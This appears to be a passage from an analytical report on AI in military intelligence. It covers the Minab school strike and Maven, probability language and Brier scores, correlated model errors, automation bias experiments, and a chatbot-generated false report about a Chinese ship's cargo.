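Even successful tracing can miss a fatal error. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The school stood on land that had once been part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound.

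A preliminary military inquiry found that officers at US Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to New York Times reporting relayed in TRT World's *One of the most devastating military errors*. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by about 2017. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

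In April 2026 it was unclear whether Palantir's Maven system had nominated the school as a target. Gupta relayed a former senior defence official's warning against assuming that it had, since the site had probably been on American target lists for years. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation have since told the Los Angeles Times that the site was entered into Maven with its old military label, along with other potential targets, and emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. On this account Maven did not discover the target, but the officials did not explain how much of the recommendation came from the software and how much from the staff using it. It is also unclear from the published accounts whether a language model was involved.

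The officials also said that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it's not clear why. Palantir responds that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both accounts could be true, since the software may have worked as Palantir intended while staff counted on a check it didn't perform.

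These findings are less certain than the children's deaths, because the officials spoke anonymously and the Pentagon had not published its report by mid-October 2026. It planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and judged the failure to update and verify the intelligence reckless, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission also reported that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials' published account does not mention a commander, so it is uncertain whether the old label explains the whole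 error. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, not that a missile had missed the base next door. Its report isn't legally binding, and the US government rejects it, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

A reviewer who traced the Minab label would have found a matching entry in an official database, but that entry had been out of date for years. Reviewers therefore also have to check when someone last confirmed the fact, and whether that confirmation is recent enough. The age limit depends on how quickly the fact can change. A vehicle's position can be wrong within minutes, as the empty farm at 09:15 shows, while the use of a building may stay the same for a decade. If the entry behind a strike is old, someone has to look at the place itself again, because rechecking the database would only turn up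 the same entry.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. If a fresh look at an image took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours of work, which 21 analysts could do in one eight-hour shift. Difficult sites would take longer, but the estimate suggests that checking each target depended on staff and priorities more than on the time available, at least for targets chosen before the war began.

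Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of the Pentagon's specialists in that field reviewed the site. It's unclear whether a review would have caught the error. Such reviews were routine but not mandatory, whereas the law, as Human Rights Watch points out, requires an attacking force to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military.

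Palantir has since added a function to Maven that reviews the underlying intelligence again and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that it has already caught some anomalies. Those catches are useful, but they don't show how many errors the function misses.

### Testing an inference against alternatives

An inference can be wrong even when every fact supporting it is correct and current. To test one, an analyst lists the alternative explanations and estimates how likely each piece of evidence would be under each explanation, including the original. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well doesn't help the analyst choose between them. The villager's report of army trucks fits both rocket launchers and military fuel trucks, so it doesn't help determine which they were.

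The software's label helps a little. Assume that the vehicles were either launchers or fuel trucks, and that before seeing the label the analyst thought launchers had a 25 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 3. Suppose that in haze the software labels 65 percent of launchers as launchers, but also 50 percent of fuel trucks. The label is then 1.3 times as likely if the vehicles are launchers:

(1/3) × (0.65/0.50) ≈ 0.43

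Odds of 0.43 to 1 are a probability of about 30 percent, so the label has raised the estimate by only five percentage points. In clear weather, the same software might label 90 percent of launchers and 10 percent of fuel trucks this way. The odds would then be 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. The label is the same in both cases, so the analyst needs to know the conditions to tell how much it should change the estimate.

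A model can draft the list of alternatives, but the analyst should write one first. Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, in which people give too much weight to the first information they receive. An early AI report of an imminent attack can influence officials even after human analysts have judged the risk to be lower. Hughes and colleagues also warn that a system trained on past assessments may repeat old conclusions instead of analyzing present circumstances. Asking a model to check its own inference is an even weaker safeguard than asking it for alternatives, since it may only produce more arguments for the explanation already in the conversation.

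### Probability words

Both inferences and forecasts usually come with a phrase such as "probably". Directive 203 gives each phrase a range:

| Phrase | Alternative phrase | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
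| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The scale prevents one reader from taking "likely" to mean 55 percent and another 95. It helps less when a decision depends on a threshold inside one of the ranges. The commander in the farm case should move the fuel if the chance of launchers is above 10 percent, but "very unlikely" covers both 6 percent and 18, so the commander should ask for a numerical estimate.

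Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, which describes how good the basis for a judgement is. An analyst might put the chance of launchers at 30 percent with low confidence because the estimate rests on one hazy video, or with high confidence because years of records show how often such sightings turn out to be launchers. The directive forbids putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence because readers confuse them. A reviewer can check a model's draft for such sentences in seconds.

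### Calibration and the Brier score

If someone forecasts a 70 percent chance that the vehicles will return by Friday and they don't, the forecast may still have been a good one. Even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster, events given a 70 percent chance fail to happen three times in ten. The outcome is still weak evidence. If a rival had put the chance at 40 percent, the vehicles' absence was twice as likely under the rival's forecast (60 percent against 30), so a reader who had trusted both equally should now favour the rival by 2 to 1. One outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecaster gave the event a probability of 0 or 100 percent.

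The way to judge forecasts is to collect many of them. Calibration means agreement between stated probabilities and how often the stated things happen, so about 70 of every 100 events forecast at 70 percent should occur. The Brier score measures the error in each forecast. It takes the stated probability *f*, subtracts the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) and squares the result:

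(*f* − *o*)²

A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The average over many forecasts is the forecaster's score, and lower is better. Here are four forecasters who judged the same 20 events, of which 14 happened:

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% for every event | No, too low | 0.25 |
| 70% for every event | Yes | 0.21 |
| 95% for every event | No, too high | 0.27 |
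| 90% for ten events (nine happened), 50% for the other ten (five happened) | Yes | 0.17 |

The second and fourth forecasters are both perfectly calibrated, but the fourth is more useful because those forecasts distinguish the more predictable events from the ones with even odds. The third does worse than someone who always says 50 percent, because squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily.

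Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes 100 independent forecasts at 70 percent will usually see between 61 and 79 of the events happen. With 20 forecasts, the usual range is 10 to 18, and a result of 10 would also be consistent with a true probability of 50 percent. A hundred forecasts about one war provide less evidence than a hundred independent forecasts, because a single surprise can make many of them wrong together.

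Language models have often been badly calibrated. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked models very hard academic questions and had them state their confidence in each answer. GPT-4o got about 3 percent right, yet the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy was around 90 percentage points. The researchers had picked questions that leading models failed, which makes any model look overconfident, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. The result is still a reason for caution on unfamiliar problems, where a model may be no better than its user at judging how likely it is to be wrong.

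The drone software's score of 0.62 has the same weakness. It means a 62 percent chance that the object is a launcher only if about 62 of every 100 past sightings with that score were launchers. Even then, those sightings may come mostly from clear days, and the rate may not hold in other weather.

A reviewer without a long record of past forecasts can still make a few quick checks on a single one. The probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 100 percent. Asking the same question several times should produce similar numbers. If three runs give 20, 45 and 70 percent, the commander shouldn't rely on any of them. The reviewer can also compare the forecast with how often similar events usually happen. If vehicles have returned to an abandoned site in one case out of ten, a 70 percent forecast that they will return needs a specific reason.

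### The values behind a recommendation

Advice such as "disperse the fuel" depends on the weight given to each harm as well as on the probability. The staff should ask for the probability, the harms and the weights on separate lines, then vary the weights within the range that reasonable officers would accept. If the advice stays the same, the disagreement about values doesn't affect it. If the advice changes, the commander has to choose the weights personally, because more intelligence won't settle that disagreement.

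The list of harms needs as much attention as the weights. A calculation that includes fuel and driving time may leave out the danger to drivers on open roads. An order of priority can also reflect a value that nobody has written down. The planners before Minab wanted strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, which made speed a high priority. A reviewer could have accepted that priority and still insisted on a fresh look at each site, even if that meant striking some of them later.

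### Why a second model is a weak check

Having another model check the draft takes little effort, but the benefit depends on whether the two models miss different errors. Two checkers that each miss 10 percent of errors will together miss only 1 percent if their misses are independent, but may miss as many as 10 percent if they tend to miss the same ones.

Models tend to err together. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four choices, models that picked among the wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs, so buying the second model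 from another company may not help much. An office would have to measure on its own work how often a second model misses an error the first has missed, because the 60 percent figure doesn't measure that.

Hughes and colleagues recommend comparing several models' outputs, along with human review, to build trust. The comparison is useful mainly for finding disagreements. If one model labels vehicles in an image as launchers and another labels them as fuel trucks, an analyst knows to check those vehicles. Agreement is weaker evidence, particularly when both models were given the same files.

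New evidence usually helps more than another reading of the existing evidence. A second drone flight could settle what the vehicles were, whereas ten models reading the first drone's record would all be limited by the same haze. Human checks have the same problem. Military targeting normally passes through several layers of verification, but none of them corrected the error in the Minab data, which TRT World relays that many officers would have been responsible for confirming. If several layers relied on the same database entry, they were closer to a single check than to several independent ones.

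### How doubt reaches the decision-maker

A careful check is of little use if the minister never learns its result. The British Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned Hughes and colleagues to study this problem. The researchers held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran an exercise about a threat to an election, in which 16 senior officials received outputs from a fictional but technically plausible AI system.

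The officials examined the AI-based intelligence much more sceptically than they would other sources. They were uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret, and they wanted corroboration from sources that did not depend on AI. Most did not ask for technical details, but a minority wanted to know how the models had been trained and how they had performed. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more careful than usual when they know researchers are watching. The exercise was also small and took place in January 2024, when officials had much less experience of these tools.

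The officials had more confidence in AI to identify events than to explain their causes. That is a reasonable general rule, since establishing a cause takes more inference. But the label on the Minab school was a simple identification, so the rule would have made it seem like one of the safer kinds of claim.

Hughes and colleagues also propose condensing information about uncertainty as it moves up the chain. An analyst may start with error rates at several settings and details of the training data. The analyst would reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to a single rating of "statistical confidence". That rating helps the analyst choose the probability phrase and the statement of confidence in the final report. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, a scale similar to Directive 203's, for this purpose.

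Compressing an assessment into a single rating suits busy readers. One interviewee thought that a report had failed if reading it took any skill or interpretation. But very different problems can get the same rating. A model that is accurate on average but erratic might be rated "moderate", and so might one that is consistent but often wrong. A minister would want to wait for more evidence from the first model, and might do better to ignore the second.

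Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a main report that anyone can read, with technical detail available on request. When AI-based intelligence supports a critical judgement, they also recommend that experts offer a short briefing just before a high-stakes meeting. Most participants thought that the report usually needs to state only that AI was involved, because the analyst has already taken the model's limits into account. In the farm case, that would omit the fact the minister most needs to know, that the word "launchers" rests on one hazy video. The report could instead include a sentence that names the weakest evidence and explains what would happen to the advice if it proved wrong. This would be shorter than a technical annex and more informative for the minister.

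## Automation bias and how it is measured

In the exercise that Hughes and colleagues ran, senior British officials were more sceptical of AI-based intelligence than of their other sources. Some staff at US Central Command relied on Maven too heavily, according to officials involved in the Minab investigation. Both scepticism and reliance can be excessive. Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting the system's advice when it should be accepted.

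### Commission and omission

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong advice from the system. Suppose the drone software in the farm case labels four fuel trucks as rocket launchers. The analyst can see a fuel hose in the video but reports launchers anyway.

In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose the software misses a fifth vehicle under the trees. An analyst who would have searched the whole picture and found it without the software now looks only at the four marked boxes. Similarly, an analyst might approve an AI summary without opening the specialist's note, and so miss the doubts that the summary left out. If Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, and took the lack of a flag to mean that the school's entry was current, they made an error of omission.

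Omission is harder to study because there is no advice to accept or reject. Researchers have to compare how often people notice a problem when the system is silent with how often they notice it without a system. Most of the experiments below measure only commission.

### Complacency, confirmation bias and justified trust

A complacent analyst stops watching how well the software is working because it has worked so far. This lack of attention can lead to automation bias, but an analyst can also be complacent for months without making an error if the software makes none. An attentive analyst can also show automation bias, by studying the video, seeing the hose and still deferring to the label.

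Confirmation bias is a preference for evidence that supports what a person already believes. An analyst who has expected launchers all week may welcome the software's label because it fits that expectation, and would have welcomed the same claim from a villager. To distinguish this from automation bias, a researcher can vary whether the system's advice agrees with the person's first judgement. Automation bias shows most clearly when people give up a correct judgement because the system contradicts it.

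Automation bias is harder to separate from justified trust, because even a reliable system is sometimes wrong. Suppose an analyst working alone identifies vehicles correctly 70 percent of the time and the software does so 90 percent of the time. Each vehicle has only two possible identifications, and the analyst and the software make errors independently. The software is right and the analyst wrong in 27 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.3). The analyst is right and the software wrong in 7 percent (0.1 × 0.7). When they disagree, the software is therefore right 27 times out of 34, or about 79 percent of the time. An analyst who knows only these rates should accept the software's answer in every disagreement, even though it will be wrong in about one in five of them.

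Now suppose that haze cuts the software's accuracy to 60 percent and leaves the analyst's unchanged. The software is then right in only 39 percent of disagreements, so the analyst should stop deferring to it. An analyst who knows about the haze and still defers shows automation bias, even when the software turns out to be right. Whether someone is biased depends on what they could have known about the system's reliability, so one bad outcome isn't enough to show bias.

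### From the cockpit to the Patriot battery

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka wrote in 1996 that people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they accept the machine's answer as a shortcut and stop looking for themselves. According to *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in medicine, Skitka and colleagues later argued that automated cues make people less likely to seek other information or to think hard about what they have. The article also describes a study of computer-read heart traces in which clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses of one heart-rhythm disorder in a quarter of cases, and some patients received drugs they did not need.

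Military cases are harder to classify because soldiers work under orders. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A soldier who follows such a practice may not be biased. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, likewise argue that leaders are at fault if they write procedures instructing personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants.

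Better software can also make users worse at catching its mistakes. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate system can still lead to fewer errors in the final reports. If a tool errs in 10 percent of reports and its users catch half of the errors, 5 percent of the final reports are wrong. If a better tool errs in 2 percent and its users catch only a tenth of the errors, 1.8 percent are wrong.

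### An experiment in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were nationally representative except in China and Russia, where they covered only city residents.

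Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using a guide to its wings and tail. They practised on five pictures, with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. Ten test rounds followed, five easier and five harder. Respondents had 10 or 7 seconds to answer, and the pictures hid some of the aircraft's features partly or completely.

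After each answer, most respondents received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn told them that this adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or was still in testing and training. They randomised whether the advice was right. In a ninth of the rounds, respondents got no advice and could not revise their answer.

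Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people switched their answer after receiving advice. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall in between. They scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. When the advice came from an AI, people with the lowest scores had an estimated 20 percent chance of switching. That chance rose to 25 percent as scores increased, then fell to 16 percent for people with the highest scores.

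That is the expected curve, but the evidence for its upper end comes from few people. Three-quarters of the scores were below about 0.31, the highest was 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. Switching also isn't the same as bias, because it includes people who took good advice and corrected a mistake.

Another reason for caution is that respondents did little better than chance in the practice rounds, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who has just learned that they can barely do the task has good reason to defer to an adviser described as extensively tested. Respondents behaved roughly this way. Those who got every practice picture wrong switched their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got them all right. Respondents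 also switched more in the harder rounds, but these combined several kinds of difficulty, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure.

People in the survey switched most often for a human analyst when they were told the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI than for a human when they were told the adviser was still in training.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course in international relations, and 236 completed the survey. They compared these cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

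This time they counted errors as well as switches. They used only the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the aircraft against the guide, and only advice from an AI. Cadets made fewer errors of commission than the public, but the paper expresses the difference in two ways that are easy to confuse:

| Result | Cadets | Public | Apparent base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
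| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI advice was wrong |
| Rejected correct AI advice | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

The paper doesn't state the base for the first and third rows, but the number of rounds indicates that it is the easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total. An AI gave the advice in four of the nine equally likely conditions, so about 524 of those rounds should have had AI advice, close to the 516 in the table. The same calculation for the public gives 1,560, close to 1,592.

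About half of that advice was correct. The rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent include the rounds with correct advice, where nobody could follow wrong advice, so they are about half of what they would be for the rounds with wrong advice alone. The adjusted rates cover only the rounds with wrong advice, so they better measure how often people go along with a machine that is wrong. On both measures, the cadets' rate is less than half the public's. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the adjusted rates are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

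The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less informative. If the advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, 229 rejections would mean they turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice pictures right, and at that rate they would already have agreed with the AI in roughly 200 of those 258 rounds.

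Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and the public both rejected good advice far more often than they followed bad advice, and that cadets were just as averse to algorithms as the public. If respondents who already agreed with the AI were counted as rejecting its advice, the figures support neither conclusion. A clean measure of how often people reject good advice would use only the rounds in which the respondent was wrong at first and the AI was right.

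### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, though they say their study cannot prove it. The two groups differed in many other ways. The cadets were mostly American men, while the comparison group came from nine countries and was 57 percent female. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when chatbots were far more common. The cadets may also have tried harder, because they were preparing for careers in which they might have to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. The comparison group got only 52 percent of the practice pictures right, even with unlimited time.

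The adjusted rates control for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and AI background, but not for country or effort. None of these five factors clearly predicted errors once the analysis controlled for group. If learning about AI were the main protection, people with more AI background should have made fewer errors within each group. The analysis found no sign of this, although with 870 observations it could have missed a modest effect.

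The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the survey said that the adviser had been through extensive testing, but whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. (The paper's tables and text give different overall switching rates, so the absolute rates are uncertain.) Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible when the claim of testing is true.

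In this experiment, however, the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was correct no more often than the one still in training. The result shows that cadets respond to a claim of testing, but not that they can tell whether the claim is justified. A supplier who described a poor system as "extensively tested" might get the same response.

### From aircraft to written assessments

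In the easier rounds, a cadet looking at a wing could check the advice using only the guide. An officer has no such guide for checking an AI-written assessment that four vehicles were probably launchers. People defer more to automated output when it is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. An officer might therefore defer more to a written assessment than the cadets did to a label.

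Another difference is that respondents in both surveys gave an answer before they saw any advice. A staff officer often opens the AI draft first and may never form an independent view. An experiment that counts changed answers would then detect no bias, because the officer had no first answer to change.

Other differences could reduce errors among senior staff. They know the region and the enemy, are accountable for the result, and can usually ask a colleague or wait for another image. The cadets had a few seconds to decide and only a small course bonus at stake. Experience can also make people too sure of their first impressions, which would increase aversion and reduce bias.

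The cadet study is therefore good evidence that two groups can differ greatly in how often they follow the same wrong advice, but not of how often a colonel would follow it. A researcher could measure that by running the kind of trial suggested earlier for the drone tool with senior officers, and including some omissions among the errors planted in the AI drafts.

### "Cognitive surrender" to a chatbot

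Experiments with chatbots are closer to this kind of work, because chatbots give advice in prose, with reasons. Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three such experiments at the Wharton School for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own reasoning. They regard this as broader than automation bias, which they associate with particular errors, since cognitive surrender includes adopting answers that are correct.

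Participants attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Some participants could ask a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

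The first experiment had 359 participants, of whom 121 had no chatbot. Those who had one used it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they used it and it was wrong, they followed it 80 percent of the time.

That figure overstates the harm the chatbot did, because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. People with one got 31.5 percent right when its answer was wrong, a drop of about 14 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only those who consulted it, they lost about 27 right answers for every 100 times they consulted it and it was wrong. People with access to the chatbot also became more confident, rating their confidence at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

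These participants were not obviously unreasonable. Most had probably found chatbots reliable for simple arithmetic, and nobody had told them that this one would often be wrong. The third experiment partly addresses this objection. Half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. They also learned after each puzzle whether they had been right, so they could notice that the chatbot was unreliable. They rejected its wrong answers 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the group without money or feedback.

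Even so, wrong answers remained costly. The table gives the share of puzzles that participants answered correctly:

| Experiment and group | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no money or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, money and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Shaw and Nave conclude that money and feedback reduced surrender, and people did reject more wrong answers. But money and feedback improved unaided work even more, so people had more right answers to lose when the chatbot was wrong. Compared with working alone, a wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points with money and feedback and about 12 without them. The difference between those two losses is uncertain, because each participant in the third experiment solved only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it doesn't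 support the idea that careful, motivated people lose less when their adviser is wrong.

### Time pressure

Military writers often expect time pressure to increase automation bias, because checking takes time. Shaw and Nave tested this in their second experiment by giving some of the 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest unlimited time. The limit reduced accuracy on puzzles without the chatbot from 46.9 to 32.6 percent, partly because a timeout counted as a wrong answer.

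Time pressure did not make people more likely to follow bad advice. Among those who consulted the chatbot, 72 percent followed its wrong answers under time pressure and 75 percent did without it. When the chatbot was right, regular users under time pressure got 71 percent of the puzzles correct, far more than people working alone with no time limit. When it was wrong, they got 12 percent correct.

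This means that a headquarters may benefit most from a reliable assistant, and be harmed most by an unreliable one, when it has the least time to check the assistant's work. A 30-second puzzle is a limited test of that idea, because the participants had no established checks to drop, whereas a staff with an hour to produce a plan could drop its checks altogether.

### Physicians and other professionals

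Physicians are a better comparison for analysts than members of the public are, because physicians have years of training, work from incomplete evidence and have to consider rival explanations. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of how physicians use ChatGPT's advice, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants practised in Pakistan and had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.

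Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical sources. One group got the recommendations unchanged, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from graded the answers for the range of diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. An agency could grade an intelligence assessment in much the same way.

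Physicians given unchanged advice averaged 84.9 percent and those given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The rate at which physicians put the right diagnosis first differed by 18 points. If these averages cover all six cases, and the planted errors did no harm in the other three, the loss in the three affected cases was about twice as large.

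The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but their design can't separate bias from justified trust, because even physicians who trust ChatGPT only as much as its accuracy warrants will make better diagnoses with good advice than with bad advice. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it doesn't show whether bad advice left physicians worse off than no advice. It does show that plausible errors can still mislead trained professionals after a 20-hour course.

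Expertise reduces these errors but doesn't eliminate them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

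*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a smaller experiment in which radiology residents saw risk estimates from a language model. They chose the right next step for the patient in 84 percent of readings when the estimate was right and 67 percent when it was wrong. Residents early in their training lost the most accuracy, while advanced residents' accuracy changed little.

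These results suggest that new analysts are at more risk than experienced ones, and that experienced analysts are at more risk when working outside a familiar region or subject. An intelligence agency can't use the results to estimate its own error rate, because the researchers chose how often the advice was wrong, usually far more often than a useful system would be, and the participants knew that no patient would suffer.

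### Rejecting good advice

Kahn and colleagues offer the USS *Vincennes* as a military case of the opposite error. In 1988, the American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Citing an earlier CSET report, they say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

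Whether that counts as algorithm aversion depends on what the crew saw and understood. It would be a clear example if sailors read the correct output and refused to believe it. If they misread the display, or acted on a colleague's mistaken report of it, they made a different error that more trust in the system would not have corrected.

Trials with physicians face the same difficulty. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model improved physicians' diagnoses. The 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, a difference that chance could easily explain, according to the review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked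 without it.

The physicians may have rejected good advice, which would be algorithm aversion. They may also have asked poor questions and never seen the advice on which the model was scored, as happened to many members of the public in the study by Bean and colleagues. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but a trial could by recording each physician's first diagnosis, the advice then shown on the screen, and the final diagnosis.

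## When an AI output looks like an official document

The physicians in these trials knew that they were reading an AI's advice. Someone who opens an intelligence report may not know, because a model can write in an agency's institutional format: the layout, headings, vocabulary and confidence phrases of its official documents. The argument that this leads to too much trust has four steps:

1. A document in an official format has usually passed human checks.
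2. Readers therefore treat the format as a sign of checking.
3. A model can produce the format without the checks.
4. So readers trust the text more than it deserves.

The last step follows only if readers also don't realise how often official-looking text now reaches them unchecked. An incident from the war with Iran seems to fit the whole argument, although the public account relies on anonymous sources.

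### The Chinese ship

An intelligence report that circulated across the US military in the spring of 2026 warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) described the incident for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

Several outlets have retold the incident, and this account follows Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. An analyst at Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's special forces, asked a chatbot to assess intelligence from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on public sources and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write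 up this conclusion in the format of a standard intelligence report, which military officials received.

The military moved to intercept the ship. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used a chatbot and that it had got the cargo wrong. Some of these details have more support than others:

| Detail | Support in CNN's reporting |
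|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two sources |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | CNN could not find out |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government system | CNN could not find out |

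The retellings disagree on some points. The Indian Express attributes the two quotations to different people. It also says the analyst gave the chatbot the secret material, whereas Ynet describes a system that combined open sources with signals intelligence held in government databases. Ynet's version makes a government tool more likely, but neither outlet claims to know. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* describes the components as "nuclear arms on board", a much bigger claim than the one CNN described.

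"Almost started a war" is partly an American source's guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that it is also unclear how officials found the error. If American forces always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, a routine check worked, though very late. If officials found the error only because one officer happened to be curious, the next false report may get through.

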